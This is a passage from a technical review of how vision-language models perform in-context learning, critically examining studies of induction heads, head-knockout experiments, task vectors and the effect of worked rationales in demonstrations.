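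This resembles how developers add a vision encoder to a trained language model, and it might explain why such models need less variety in their image data than in their text. The effect of model size is also consistent with this explanation. Larger models trained on one modality needed more varied data before they relied on the prompt, because they could memorise more, but they needed less variety when learning a second modality after pretraining on the first.

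The asymmetry comes from the order of training. When the researchers trained on both modalities from scratch, variety in the second modality mattered more. With four examples per class in each prompt and 8,192 classes in the first modality, raising the number of second-modality classes from 2,048 to 8,192 increased in-context accuracy from 56% to 88%. With 2,048 classes in the second modality, accuracy stayed between 56% and 59% as the number of first-modality classes varied. The results are noisy, though, since accuracy fell from 88% to 58% when the number of second-modality classes rose further to 16,384. When each class appeared only once in a prompt, accuracy stayed between 25% and 31% regardless of the number of classes.

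Huang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the prompt's layout. The label comes directly after the second-modality item, so a previous-token head picks up that item. Training with the two items in the opposite order would test this explanation.

In the pretrained model, disabling the strongest previous-token head reduced in-context accuracy from 97.0% to 19.9%. Disabling the strongest induction head reduced it to 6.2%, about the same as guessing randomly among the 16 labels of the second modality. Accuracy also depended on both modalities. Replacing the second-modality items with zeros reduced it to 33.6%, and doing the same to the first-modality items reduced it to 6.3%.

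How the circuit adapts to the second modality is less certain. Across training runs, accuracy in the second stage correlated with how much attention the induction head gave to the right labels (0.70) and how much the previous-token head gave to the position one step back (0.58). Attention two steps back would pick up the first-modality item directly. The paper calls its correlation with accuracy negligible, but the full table in the appendix gives 0.48, so the circuit may use both items more directly than the paper suggests.

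### Disabling heads in Qwen2.5-VL

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same circuit in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 576 attention heads. They used Open-MI, a task in which the prompt names two kinds of pictured object and the model has to name the object in the query image. When they ranked the heads by their attention patterns, seven of the ten strongest previous-token heads were also among the 20 strongest in the text-only model Qwen2.5-3B. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so these heads probably came from the vision-language model's underlying language model.

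On 50 new questions, they knocked out the top heads, meaning that they set the output of those heads to zero:

| Heads knocked out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Top 5 previous-token heads | 0.65 |
| Top 5 induction heads | 0.58 |
| Both groups | 0.56 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |

The researchers take this as proof that the induction heads cause in-context learning in the model, but they tested it on only 50 questions. The fall from 0.74 to 0.58 is therefore a difference of eight answers, and each score has a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points. The score of 0.65 isn't possible for a single run on 50 questions if each answer is right or wrong. The study also reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so some of the drop could come from removing any five heads from a small model. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) includes this control for text models,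 removing an equal number of random heads in each layer.

Even with such a control, a knockout experiment can lead researchers to credit the wrong mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 text models with up to 7 billion parameters. Knocking out induction heads hurt accuracy more than knocking out random heads did. But some of the induction heads were also function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. When they spared the top function-vector heads, knocking out induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as knocking out random heads. Knocking out function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy a lot.

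Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to different definitions of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads matter more than function-vector heads on that measure in most of the models. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on a task with demonstrations, and function-vector heads matter more on that kind of measure in the text results. The five induction heads that Huang and colleagues report could include some function-vector heads.

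A training experiment adds some support for their account. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 100 Open-MI examples. As accuracy rose, the induction heads attended more to the labels while the previous-token heads hardly changed, just as in the two-layer models. This is again a correlation, measured on 16 test examples. The two-layer results are solid, but the researchers describe the transfer to a real vision-language model as a "qualitative bridge", and the evidence that the same circuit drives in-context learning there is still weak.

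### The odd one out

Yu Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, began with a larger model's failures. In their task, an image might show several green circles, one green star and one gray circle. The correct answer is "star" if the demonstrations pick out the odd shape and "gray" if they pick out the odd colour. A text version describes the same objects in a sentence, so only the form of the input changes.

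| Model | Text, no demonstrations | Images, no demonstrations | Text, four demonstrations | Images, four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 45.2% | 88.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 43.6% | 80.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% | 44.6% | 91.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% | 48.0% | 89.7% | 78.8% |

Without demonstrations, the model has no information about whether shape or colour matters, so even a model that recognises every object would be right only about half the time. Most of the scores in the first two columns are close to that limit, so poor object recognition doesn't explain the gap on its own. Four demonstrations raise Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by almost 50 points in text but only 18 with images.

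Wang and Li sorted the wrong answers into two kinds. In some, the model used the wrong attribute, for example by answering "star" when the demonstrations were about colour. In others, it used the right attribute but named the wrong value, such as "square" instead of "star". Both kinds were more common with images than with text, so the model had trouble both identifying the rule and applying it to the picture.

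### Attention in the middle and late layers

Wang and Li then measured where attention goes in each layer. They divided every demonstration image into the object that justifies the answer, the object that is odd in the other respect, and everything else. In the middle layers, the token for the demonstration's label gave most of its attention to the object that justifies the answer, whether or not the model went on to answer the query correctly. In early and late layers, this attention was spread out.

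By contrast, the final token of the query, where the model produces its answer, gave almost no attention in the middle layers to the demonstration labels or the objects those labels were based on. That attention rose only in late layers. The researchers found the same timing on 50 questions about more realistic images, in which they marked the relevant regions by hand. In Gemma-3-12B, attention from the final token to the demonstrations was about ten times higher from layer 29 on than in layers 10 to 20.

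They conclude that the model works out the task in the middle layers but fails to transfer it to the query, because the task is no longer reliably represented in the demonstrations by the time the query draws on them. The timing alone doesn't support this, because an induction circuit also gathers information at the label positions first and uses it at the query later. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Haolin Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that previous-token heads act mainly in early layers and induction heads in middle to late ones. They studied text classification with Llama 2 and other models, where in-context learning works well.

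Each layer adds to the running state at a position, so the information a label gained in the middle layers remains after it stops attending to its image, unless a later layer overwrites it. Showing that the task had disappeared would require examining the late states, for example by testing whether a simple classifier can still determine from them whether the rule was about shape or colour. It would also help to know when the query draws on the demonstrations in the text version of the task, where the same models usually succeed.

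### What attention maps leave out

An attention map shows the weights $\alpha_p$ but not the content that the head passes on. A head can put nearly all its weight on the right object while the matrices that produce its output, $O$ and $V$, discard everything that identifies that object.

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, gave Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models several photos and asked about the one that contained, say, a zebra. They ranked the models' attention heads by how often each gave the most attention to the right photo, and then by how often a small network trained on the head's output could pick out the right photo from 1,200 candidates. The top 100 heads in the two rankings had only 35 to 47 in common. Knocking out these shared heads had the most consistent effect on the models' answers. The effect of knocking out heads that were in only one top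 100 was harder to distinguish from that of knocking out random heads.

Attention can also be necessary for an answer and still be a weak sign of whether the answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the sharpness of attention to the image explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a more elaborate predictor that used attention from all 32 layers scored 0.725, while one that used a single internal state scored 0.956. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but some of its figures are the same as the first paper's, so it doesn't independently confirm the findings.

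Attention maps therefore help researchers choose what to test, but a causal claim also needs an intervention. The peacock study supported its attention measurements by hiding tokens, and Wang and Li ran two interventions.

### Testing the causal claim

In their first intervention, Wang and Li made attention to the images uniform, so that every visual token received the same weight:

| Model | No demonstrations | Four demonstrations | Four demonstrations, uniform attention |
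|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.20% | 69.09% | 45.44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.60% | 78.45% | 52.19% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.60% | 72.93% | 50.56% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.00% | 78.62% | 0.0% |

The first three rows fit their explanation fairly well. Accuracy falls to roughly what one would expect from a model that can see the query image but has to guess between shape and colour. The last row does not fit, because Gemma-3-27B should still score about 48% without the benefit of the demonstrations, and even guessing at random among the 14 possible shapes and colours would be right about 7% of the time. Its score of 0.0% suggests that it no longer produced usable answers.

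If the change broke something more general in one model, it may have done so to a lesser degree in the others. Wang and Li describe applying it to attention over all image tokens, and do not mention limiting it to the demonstration images or to the middle layers that their claim is about. The result shows that these models need focused attention to images, which is much less specific than Wang and Li's conclusion.

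The table also seems to combine results from two datasets. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 69.09% with four demonstrations here but 63.60% in the first comparison with text, probably because the paper uses two versions of the odd-one-out task. The comparison with text uses 1,000 queries, while the tests of the repair method use 290 queries in the style of TrueMICL. The four-demonstration scores in the uniform-attention table exactly match the baselines for the repair method, but the scores without demonstrations match those in the comparison with text. The large drops are still real, since the last two columns probably come from the same dataset, but the comparison with performance without demonstrations is only approximate.

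Attention knockout would allow a more specific test, because it blocks attention only between chosen sets of tokens (*From Vision to Language*, 2026). The version in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) adds $-\infty$ to the chosen attention scores, which sets those weights to zero and increases the remaining weights to make up the difference. The block can be limited to certain tokens and layers. For the odd-one-out task, one could stop the demonstration labels from attending to their own images in the middle layers only, without blocking attention to the query image. If Wang and Li are right, the model should lose the benefit of the demonstrations but still give sensible answers.

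Their second intervention tries to repair the supposed fault. The method, Mapping-Guided Inference, finds the layer in which the demonstration labels attend most sharply to their images and notes which visual tokens stand out there. In later layers, it then multiplies the query's attention to those tokens, by a factor of 2 in most tests. (The main text describes adding one attention map to another, but the appendix says that this worked less well and that the experiments used multiplication.)

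The gains were small, at most 1.1 points across four models and four tasks, and there was no change in two of the 16 comparisons. On the odd-one-out task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 69.09% to 70.17%, or about three more correct answers out of 290. When the researchers varied the factor for this model, accuracy was 68.28% at a factor of 1, which changes nothing, and 68.97% at the best setting. Even the best setting scored below the 69.09% they report elsewhere for the unmodified model, so differences of this size may be noise.

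This method closes almost none of the gap of about 25 points between text and images. If failed transfer caused most of that gap, restoring transfer should close much of it. So either the method doesn't restore transfer or failed transfer isn't the main problem. The method may not restore transfer because it directs the query to the demonstration images, whereas in an induction circuit the query would draw on the labels, where the relevant information has already been gathered. In either case, the result gives little support to the claim that Wang and Li have found the bottleneck.

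### Copying a label or applying a rule

A circuit that copies labels can solve Open-MI, because the correct name is in the prompt, but it can't solve the odd-one-out task in general. If the demonstrations have the answers "red" and "blue" and the query's odd object is grey, the model has to infer from the demonstrations that it should go by colour, then find the answer in the query image. Copying can also fail on TrueMICL's clocks, where the answer is the product of two numbers and may not appear in the prompt.

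The two-layer experiments couldn't have revealed a circuit for such tasks, because the models could always succeed by copying a label. What a small model learns depends on what its training requires. Melody Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small text models to complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB with arbitrary tokens. They then altered the internal state that should represent the rule and recorded how often the model switched to the answer for the other rule. The model almost never switched when trained on 200 examples but always did when trained on 100,000, which suggests that varied data had led it to represent the rule itself.

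Large text models also have circuits that carry a rule from the examples to the query. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2 9B sums in which every answer was one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The expected answer is 7, which the model can't copy from these examples. They found a circuit with the same layout as an induction circuit. At each example's answer, previous-token heads register the difference between the model's predicted sum and the number given. At the query, later heads retrieve this difference and add one to the result.

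To test this, the researchers replaced the output of six of the later heads with their output on ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model answered every question with the ordinary sum. Replacing six random heads had little effect. This is much stronger evidence than the Qwen2.5-VL knockout, because the model kept its ability to add and lost only the extra step, and the study included a random control.

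The attention heads that carry rules seem to be mostly different from the ones that copy. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yukang Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied ABA and ABB patterns in Llama3-70B. Some heads convert tokens into abstract roles (A or B), others predict which role comes next, and a third group retrieves the token that has that role in the query. A head's contribution to predicting the next role correlated strongly with its function-vector score (0.82), but barely with its score as an ordinary induction head (0.13).

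So the copying circuit alone can't account for tasks that require a rule, though a circuit with a similar layout might. All the rule circuits described here come from text models. A vision-language model would also have to extract the right properties from each image and keep them attached to the right object. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that vision-language models use an object's position to tie its features together. If the rule circuit sits in the language model and receives incomplete information from the images, that would explain why Qwen3-VL-8B almost always found the rule once Shabtay and colleagues gave it the demonstrations as text. No experiment described here has traced such a circuit from the demonstration images to the answer.

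Scores on rule tasks also depend heavily on the test. Huang and colleagues report 8.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a task where the model must infer an arithmetic operation from images. Wang and Li report 77.6% for the same model on their version of the task. Their version follows the format of TrueMICL, whose questions can give away part of the rule. A study of the circuit would have to use questions without such hints, or it could trace how the model follows the wording of the question.

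## Is the task stored in a single internal vector?

For some simple tasks, inserting a single vector, called a task vector, into a vision-language model is enough to make it do the task without demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) introduced the idea for text models, proposing that a model compresses its demonstrations into a vector and then applies that vector to the query. Experiments with images support the weaker claim that such a vector can be enough, but they don't show that models normally work this way.

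### Moving a task from text to images

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, used activation patching to test whether a vector made from text would work on an image. For the task of naming capitals, they ran the model on five text examples, such as "Greece" and "Athens", with a colon before each answer. They saved the state at the last colon in one layer, at the point where the model is about to produce a capital. The prompt for a second run contained only an image representing a new country and the same punctuation. When this run reached the same layer, they overwrote the state at the final colon with the saved one and let the model continue. The two runs are

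$$v = \mathrm{state}_l(E)$$

$$y = \mathrm{answer}(x;\ \mathrm{state}_l \leftarrow v)$$

Here $E$ is the prompt with the text examples, $v$ is the state saved from layer $l$, $x$ is the prompt with the new image, and $y$ is the answer. The arrow means $v$ replaces the state at the final colon in layer $l$. If the model names the right capital, the instruction to name a capital must have come from $v$, because nothing else in the second run specifies the task.

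The researchers did this for six tasks: a country's capital, a country's currency, an animal's Latin name, the word for its young, a food's colour and a food's flavour. For each model they chose the layer that worked best on 30 validation examples per task, then tested on 100 others. An answer counted as correct if its first token matched the label. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Text examples in prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in prompt | Vector from image examples |
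|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

LLaVA-1.5 can't learn from image examples, so it has no scores for them. Without examples or a vector, all three models scored 0% or 1%.

### A task summary that the model fails to apply

One vector worked much better than the full text examples it came from. With the examples in the prompt, the models often just captioned the image or repeated part of the input. Each position in these models can draw only on earlier positions, so adding an image after the examples doesn't change the states at the examples. So the prompt that led to 18% accuracy in Idefics2 also produced a usable summary of the task, but the model failed to apply it to the image.

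This failure depends on the task. Luo and colleagues also tested Idefics2 on three kinds of question from VQAv2, such as the colour of a shirt, using detailed text descriptions of photos as examples. Accuracy was 63% with these examples in the prompt and 69% with their vector, a far smaller gap.

In Idefics2, replacing image examples with their vector lowered accuracy from 43% to 31%, so the model was getting something from the examples that the vector didn't contain. Wang and Li suggest that image demonstrations fail because models don't carry the task from the demonstrations to the query, but that doesn't follow.

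It is also unclear whether text examples are a better source than images. The lead of 51% over 43% comes entirely from the task about young animals, where Idefics2 scored 62% with the text vector and 12% with image examples. On the other five tasks, the average is 48% with text and 49% with images.

### Other sources for the vector

Luo and colleagues found that a vision-language model can also use task vectors from the language model it is built on. Idefics2 scored 52% with vectors from its language model, Mistral, and 51% with its own. LLaVA-1.5 scored 37% with vectors from its language model, Vicuna, and 32% with its own. The cosine similarity between a vision-language model's vector and its language model's vector for the same task was 0.89 for Idefics2 and 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Vectors for different tasks averaged 0.58. Training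 on images seems to have left these task representations largely intact.

An instruction such as "The capital city of the country:" can also supply the vector. In Idefics2, vectors from instructions worked about as well as vectors from five examples, and averaging the two worked better than either alone. The vectors could also override a question already in the prompt. When the researchers patched in the vector for a different question about the image, the model attempted the new question 36% of the time, compared with 9% when they put that question in the system prompt instead. GPT-4o judged only whether the model attempted the new question, so these figures don't measure correct answers.

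Luo and colleagues conclude that examples and instructions, in text or images, lead to a shared representation. To see how it develops, they converted the model's internal state at the prompt's last colon into words at each layer. Roughly the first half of the layers gave the colon itself, the next 40% gave words about the task, such as "headquarters" for a task about capitals, and the last 10% gave answers. The pattern was similar for text and image examples, but the words from image examples were noisier and included "yes", "none" and "anger" for a task about food flavours.

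Similar vectors can still come from different computations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared vectors from instructions with vectors from demonstrations in text models and found that the two types depend on different but partly overlapping components. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some attention heads mattered for only one type of vector.

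### Averaging many demonstrations

A prompt can hold only so many images. Qwen-VL uses 256 tokens per image and accepts 8,192 tokens in total, so 32 images would fill it before any text. Brandon Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, avoid this limit by spreading the demonstrations over many runs and averaging the results. If $I_t$ is the prompt in run $t$ and $z_j(I_t)$ is the output of attention head $j$ at its last token, the average over $T$ runs is

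$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_j(I_t)$$

With $N$ demonstrations in each run, $\mu_j$ reflects $N \times T$ demonstrations. The method then chooses which heads receive these averages by trying different sets on examples with known answers and gradually favouring those that make the right answers more probable. For a new query, it replaces the outputs of the chosen heads with their averages. Brandon Huang and colleagues report that this works better than prompts without demonstrations and most prompts with a few demonstrations.

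The method shows that a model can use information from more demonstrations than fit in its prompt. It is weaker evidence about where the model itself stores a task, because the method inserts the averages into several heads, which can be in different layers, and these averages would not occur in an ordinary run. The method also uses labelled examples to choose the heads, so some of the benefit comes from that search.

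### Finding the heads for a spatial relation

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) choose attention heads by measuring the effect of each one. The model's task is to name the object in a certain relation to another, such as the one above the cup. The prompt contains four demonstrations of the relation but not its name.

The researchers first average each head's output over many prompts for the same relation. They then build prompts with uninformative demonstrations, in which each answer follows a different relation. Into these they insert one head's average at a time and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

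$$\text{effect}_j = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_j \leftarrow \bar{a}_j) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the uninformative prompt, $a_j$ is the normal output of head $j$ and $\bar{a}_j$ is its average for the relation. This method is called causal mediation analysis. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects. The researchers add it to the state at the last token of a prompt without demonstrations.

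They tested OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, and also fine-tuned the vectors on 1,000 labelled examples while leaving the models unchanged. On artificial images of objects that were not used to make the vectors, the accuracies were:

| Model | Four demonstrations | Extracted vector | Fine-tuned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

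Each image contains five objects besides the one in the question, so picking one of them at random would be right 20% of the time. Qwen3-VL did barely better than that with demonstrations, and its extracted vector added little. The large gain came from fine-tuning, which shows that Qwen3-VL can find the right object when given the relation to use. But the gain is weak evidence that the demonstrations had created a good representation of the relation.

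Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" to handle diagonal relations, such as "above left". They weighted each vector by how well it predicted the answer to a single example. Qwen3-VL reached 45.1% with the combined vectors and 28.7% with four ordinary demonstrations.

### Does the model normally use such a vector?

All these experiments insert a vector and look for better answers. A positive result shows that the vector can be sufficient in that setting, but training can produce a sufficient vector that the model would never have formed. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Haolin Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained vectors directly on the correct answers for seven text tasks. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors averaged 83.5%, while vectors extracted from demonstrations by two standard methods reached about 37%.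 The trained vectors did slightly better than the demonstrations. They also worked at the fourth token of the prompt, where extracted vectors scored below 3%.

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) report a similar result for multimodal models in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*. They train one vector for the tokens that produce the answer and another for most of the remaining prompt, and add both at the model's input. On VQAv2, Idefics2 scored 47.6% without demonstrations, 67.6% with 16 and 73.4% with the two trained vectors. In tests on Idefics2 and a LLaVA model, one vector always did worse than two, and three or seven did no better.

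Much of this improvement seems to come from getting the model to give an answer it already had. Without the vectors, the correct first token often ranked highest among the possible answers, but Idefics2 almost never generated it. Vectors extracted from demonstrations without any training helped much less, leaving Idefics2 close to its accuracy without demonstrations on a mix of question-answering and classification datasets. So extracted vectors may not work as well on more varied questions as they did on Luo and colleagues' six tasks.

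Removing a component during normal in-context learning gives better evidence that a model relies on it. Yin and Steinhardt found such evidence in text models by knocking out function-vector heads, but not all of these heads help. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) found that some candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models suppress the correct answer, and that removing them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Heads with opposite effects can nearly cancel out, so individual heads may matter even when their combined effect is small.

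A vector that fully replaces the demonstrations should reproduce the model's wrong answers and uncertainty as well as its correct answers. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) therefore compare the probabilities the model gives to all possible labels with the vector and with the demonstrations. In text classification, vectors that more closely matched the probabilities from the demonstrations usually gave higher accuracy. The paper's method computes a different vector for each query and improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods. This suggests that a single fixed vector misses some of what demonstrations do, since their effect can depend on the query.

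### Longer and compositional tasks

Luo and colleagues used six tasks with short answers and scored only the first token. The most direct tests of longer tasks so far use text. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Yuxuan Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) patched vectors into Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors taken after more examples worked better, as expected if they summarise the examples. On the two exceptions, which involved counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached with 32 examples in the prompt.

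When a task had several different parts, such as giving the antonym of one word and then performing a different operation on the next, the vector usually supported only the first part. Li and colleagues found that representations of the later parts form at the commas just before their answers. Patching only the commas didn't fully restore the later parts, so the information may be spread over several positions. One vector was enough for some longer tasks, including some that repeat the same operation.

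A task can also be too complex for one vector even when its answer is a single letter. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-7B on swapping the case of letters, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". The model scored 100% with ten demonstrations but 55% with a single task vector, because it gave the right letter but often in the wrong case. With a separate vector for each half of the task, it scored 91% from lower to upper case and 99% from upper to lower.

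They had predicted this from a simplified transformer, in which a task vector acts like a single demonstration that blends the originals. A single demonstration gives the model a rank-one matrix $W$, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. To swap $x$ and $y$, the matrix would have to satisfy

$$Wx = y, \qquad Wy = x$$

Both outputs are multiples of one vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, which equals $x$ only if $c$ is 1 or −1. So one vector could copy an item or reverse its sign, but could not swap two unrelated items. Llama-7B is much more complicated, but the prediction fits its results quite well. The vector did well at copying letters (98%) and fairly well at antonyms (73%), which the researchers treat as a kind of sign reversal. On swap tasks in Llama-13B with four demonstrations in the prompt, replacing the states at all the arrows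 between inputs and answers gave 72.5%, and replacing only the last gave 70.4%.

Adding task vectors can work when the combined task is a simple sum of its parts. Haolin Yang and colleagues added a trained vector for translating English into French to one for changing masculine words to feminine. The sum could turn "actor" into "actrice", and it did better on such words than ordinary demonstrations. The diagonal relations in Fu and colleagues' images are a similar visual example.

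Ding and colleagues got better captions from Idefics2 with their two trained vectors than with up to 32 demonstrations, so output length alone isn't the obstacle. But captioning is a familiar task. A harder test of whether one vector can hold a rule learned from images would be to patch a vector from solved examples of TrueMICL's clock task into a run with a new clock.

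## Do worked solutions in the examples change how the model reasons?

A demonstration can include a rationale, the steps that lead from the question to the answer. Each demonstration then has the form $(I_i, Q_i, R_i, A_i)$, and the model writes its own trace for the query. The rationales might teach the model a method, or they might only show it how long to reason and how to lay out the answer.

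*Mimicking or Reasoning* (Chengyue Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Demonstrations rarely helped, with or without rationales.

### Examples from another dataset

The first experiments used demonstrations that gave answers without worked solutions. If a model learns from these how to answer questions about photos, it should also benefit from examples in a similar dataset. OpenFlamingo mostly didn't when tested on OK-VQA and TextVQA, which asks about writing in the image. Its accuracy rose steadily with more examples from the query's own dataset, but rose little or not at all with more examples from the other one.

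The results for two newer models, each with 16 randomly chosen demonstrations, are less uniform:

| Model | Query dataset | No demonstrations | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2-8B | TextVQA | 64.6% | 67.5% | 68.6% |
| IDEFICS2-8B | OK-VQA | 56.5% | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | TextVQA | 79.1% | 78.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | OK-VQA | 54.1% | 54.9% | 53.3% |

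On TextVQA, IDEFICS2 did slightly better with examples from OK-VQA, so changing the dataset doesn't always remove the benefit. The source mattered more when the researchers picked examples similar to the query. With 32 such examples, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on OK-VQA rose to 59.1% when they came from OK-VQA and fell to 48.6% when they came from TextVQA.

Copying could explain both changes, since the answer to a similar OK-VQA question is often usable and text from another image usually isn't. Huang and colleagues show cases where a model copied an answer from a demonstration, but they don't report how often this happened.

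### Gains from the answer format

These first tests counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. OpenFlamingo lost credit for a correct answer because it used two words where the accepted answer had one. Demonstrations can therefore raise the score by showing the accepted wording, even if the model doesn't understand the images any better.

Llama-3.2-11B's results suggest how large this effect can be. A single demonstration raised its TextVQA score from 53.9% to 74.5%. On three other datasets, where GPT-4o mini judged the answers, demonstrations raised its score by at most 1.3 points. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

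Text models provide a cleaner comparison. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave Qwen2.5-7B one worked solution from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model scored 3.0% when the scoring program looked for the dataset's answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number. This means the model could solve most of the problems but hadn't learned to use the marker from one example.

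### When a reasoning model sees only answers

Huang and colleagues then compared four protocols, giving demonstrations with and without rationales to both base models and versions of them trained to reason before answering.

One of these combinations has a built-in mismatch. A reasoning model is supposed to write a rationale and then an answer, but demonstrations without rationales suggest that it should answer immediately. To remove the mismatch, the researchers had the model solve each demonstration in advance and put its reasoning and answer into the prompt, in the layout it had learned in training. For LLaVA-CoT, the reasoning version of Llama-3.2-11B, the results with eight demonstrations were:

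| Dataset | No demonstrations | Answers only | Rationales and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 94.55% | 84.78% | 90.48% |
| M³CoT | 56.26% | 42.28% | 50.99% |
| A-OKVQA | 87.42% | 83.14% | 83.23% |

On ScienceQA, answer-only demonstrations lowered the model's score by 9.8 points. Adding rationales recovered 5.7 of those points, but the model still did best with no demonstrations. Adding rationales had a smaller effect on the other two reasoning models in this test, ranging from a gain of 2.9 points to a loss of 0.3.

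Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the consistent format. That is plausible, but the rationales also added content. Swapping the rationales among the demonstrations while keeping the layout would have separated the effect of the format from that of the content.

### Number, choice and quality of the examples

Huang and colleagues compared each model's score without demonstrations to its best score with one, two, four or eight, across three reasoning datasets. Demonstrations helped in only 15 of 42 comparisons, even though picking the best of four scores favours demonstrations. The largest gain was 3.3 points on M³CoT, for Gemini 2.0 Flash with reasoning.

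The number of demonstrations made almost no difference to some models. VL-Rethinker-7B, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored between 90.18% and 90.23% on ScienceQA with one, two, four or eight demonstrations. Other models got worse as demonstrations were added. On M³CoT, InternVL2.5-8B-MPO fell from 73.5% with none to 69.0% with one and 63.4% with eight.

Choosing demonstrations similar to the query helped the base Llama model on three datasets, but for LLaVA-CoT it worked worse than choosing them at random. The researchers suggest that similar questions often have similar answers, which a base model can copy, but the rationales for those answers can be quite different.

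To test whether poor rationales were to blame, they removed demonstrations that the model had answered incorrectly, or had it rewrite the dataset's own rationale in its usual layout. No combination of these changes moved VL-Rethinker-7B's accuracy by more than 1.5 points. They conclude that the models are insensitive to rationale quality, but in their full results, removing the incorrect demonstrations raised InternVL2.5-4B-MPO's accuracy on M³CoT by 3.0 to 7.3 points. Its best score with demonstrations was still below the 64.5% it reached without them.

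### Did the models learn a method?

More and better rationales usually didn't help, as they should have if the models had learned a method from them. This supports the view that these models learned little more than a format from their examples.

However, the models had few opportunities to learn a method in this experiment. In the main tests, the model wrote the rationales itself, so they contained only methods it could already use. The datasets' own rationales could have added something new, but the questions made sense without examples, and several models had already trained on the same datasets. The InternVL2.5 models, for instance, had trained on ScienceQA and scored 97% to 99% on it without demonstrations. The conclusion also doesn't extend to newer models on tasks with more room for improvement. In an enlarged version of their test, Kun Wang and colleagues found that answer-only demonstrations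 raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy by 7 to 25 points on all five tasks.

Rationales did worse still in *FewMMBench* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison of 26 open vision-language models with up to 9 billion parameters, on tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations. Adding rationales to the demonstrations lowered accuracy for every model tested this way. The rationales' style was unfamiliar to most of the models, but that can't fully explain the drop, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which wrote the rationales, was also among the models tested. The models also had to write out their reasoning in this condition, which may have hurt on questions that mainly require looking at the picture.

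### Content, style and length

The most direct tests of what models take from a worked solution use text models. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 reasoning models up to 128 solved geometry problems. A second version kept every question and answer but replaced every rationale with the one from the first example. This preserves the general format, but after the first example the rationales no longer match their problems.

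| Model | Rationales | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Matching | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same one repeated | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Matching | 66.2% | 73.1% |
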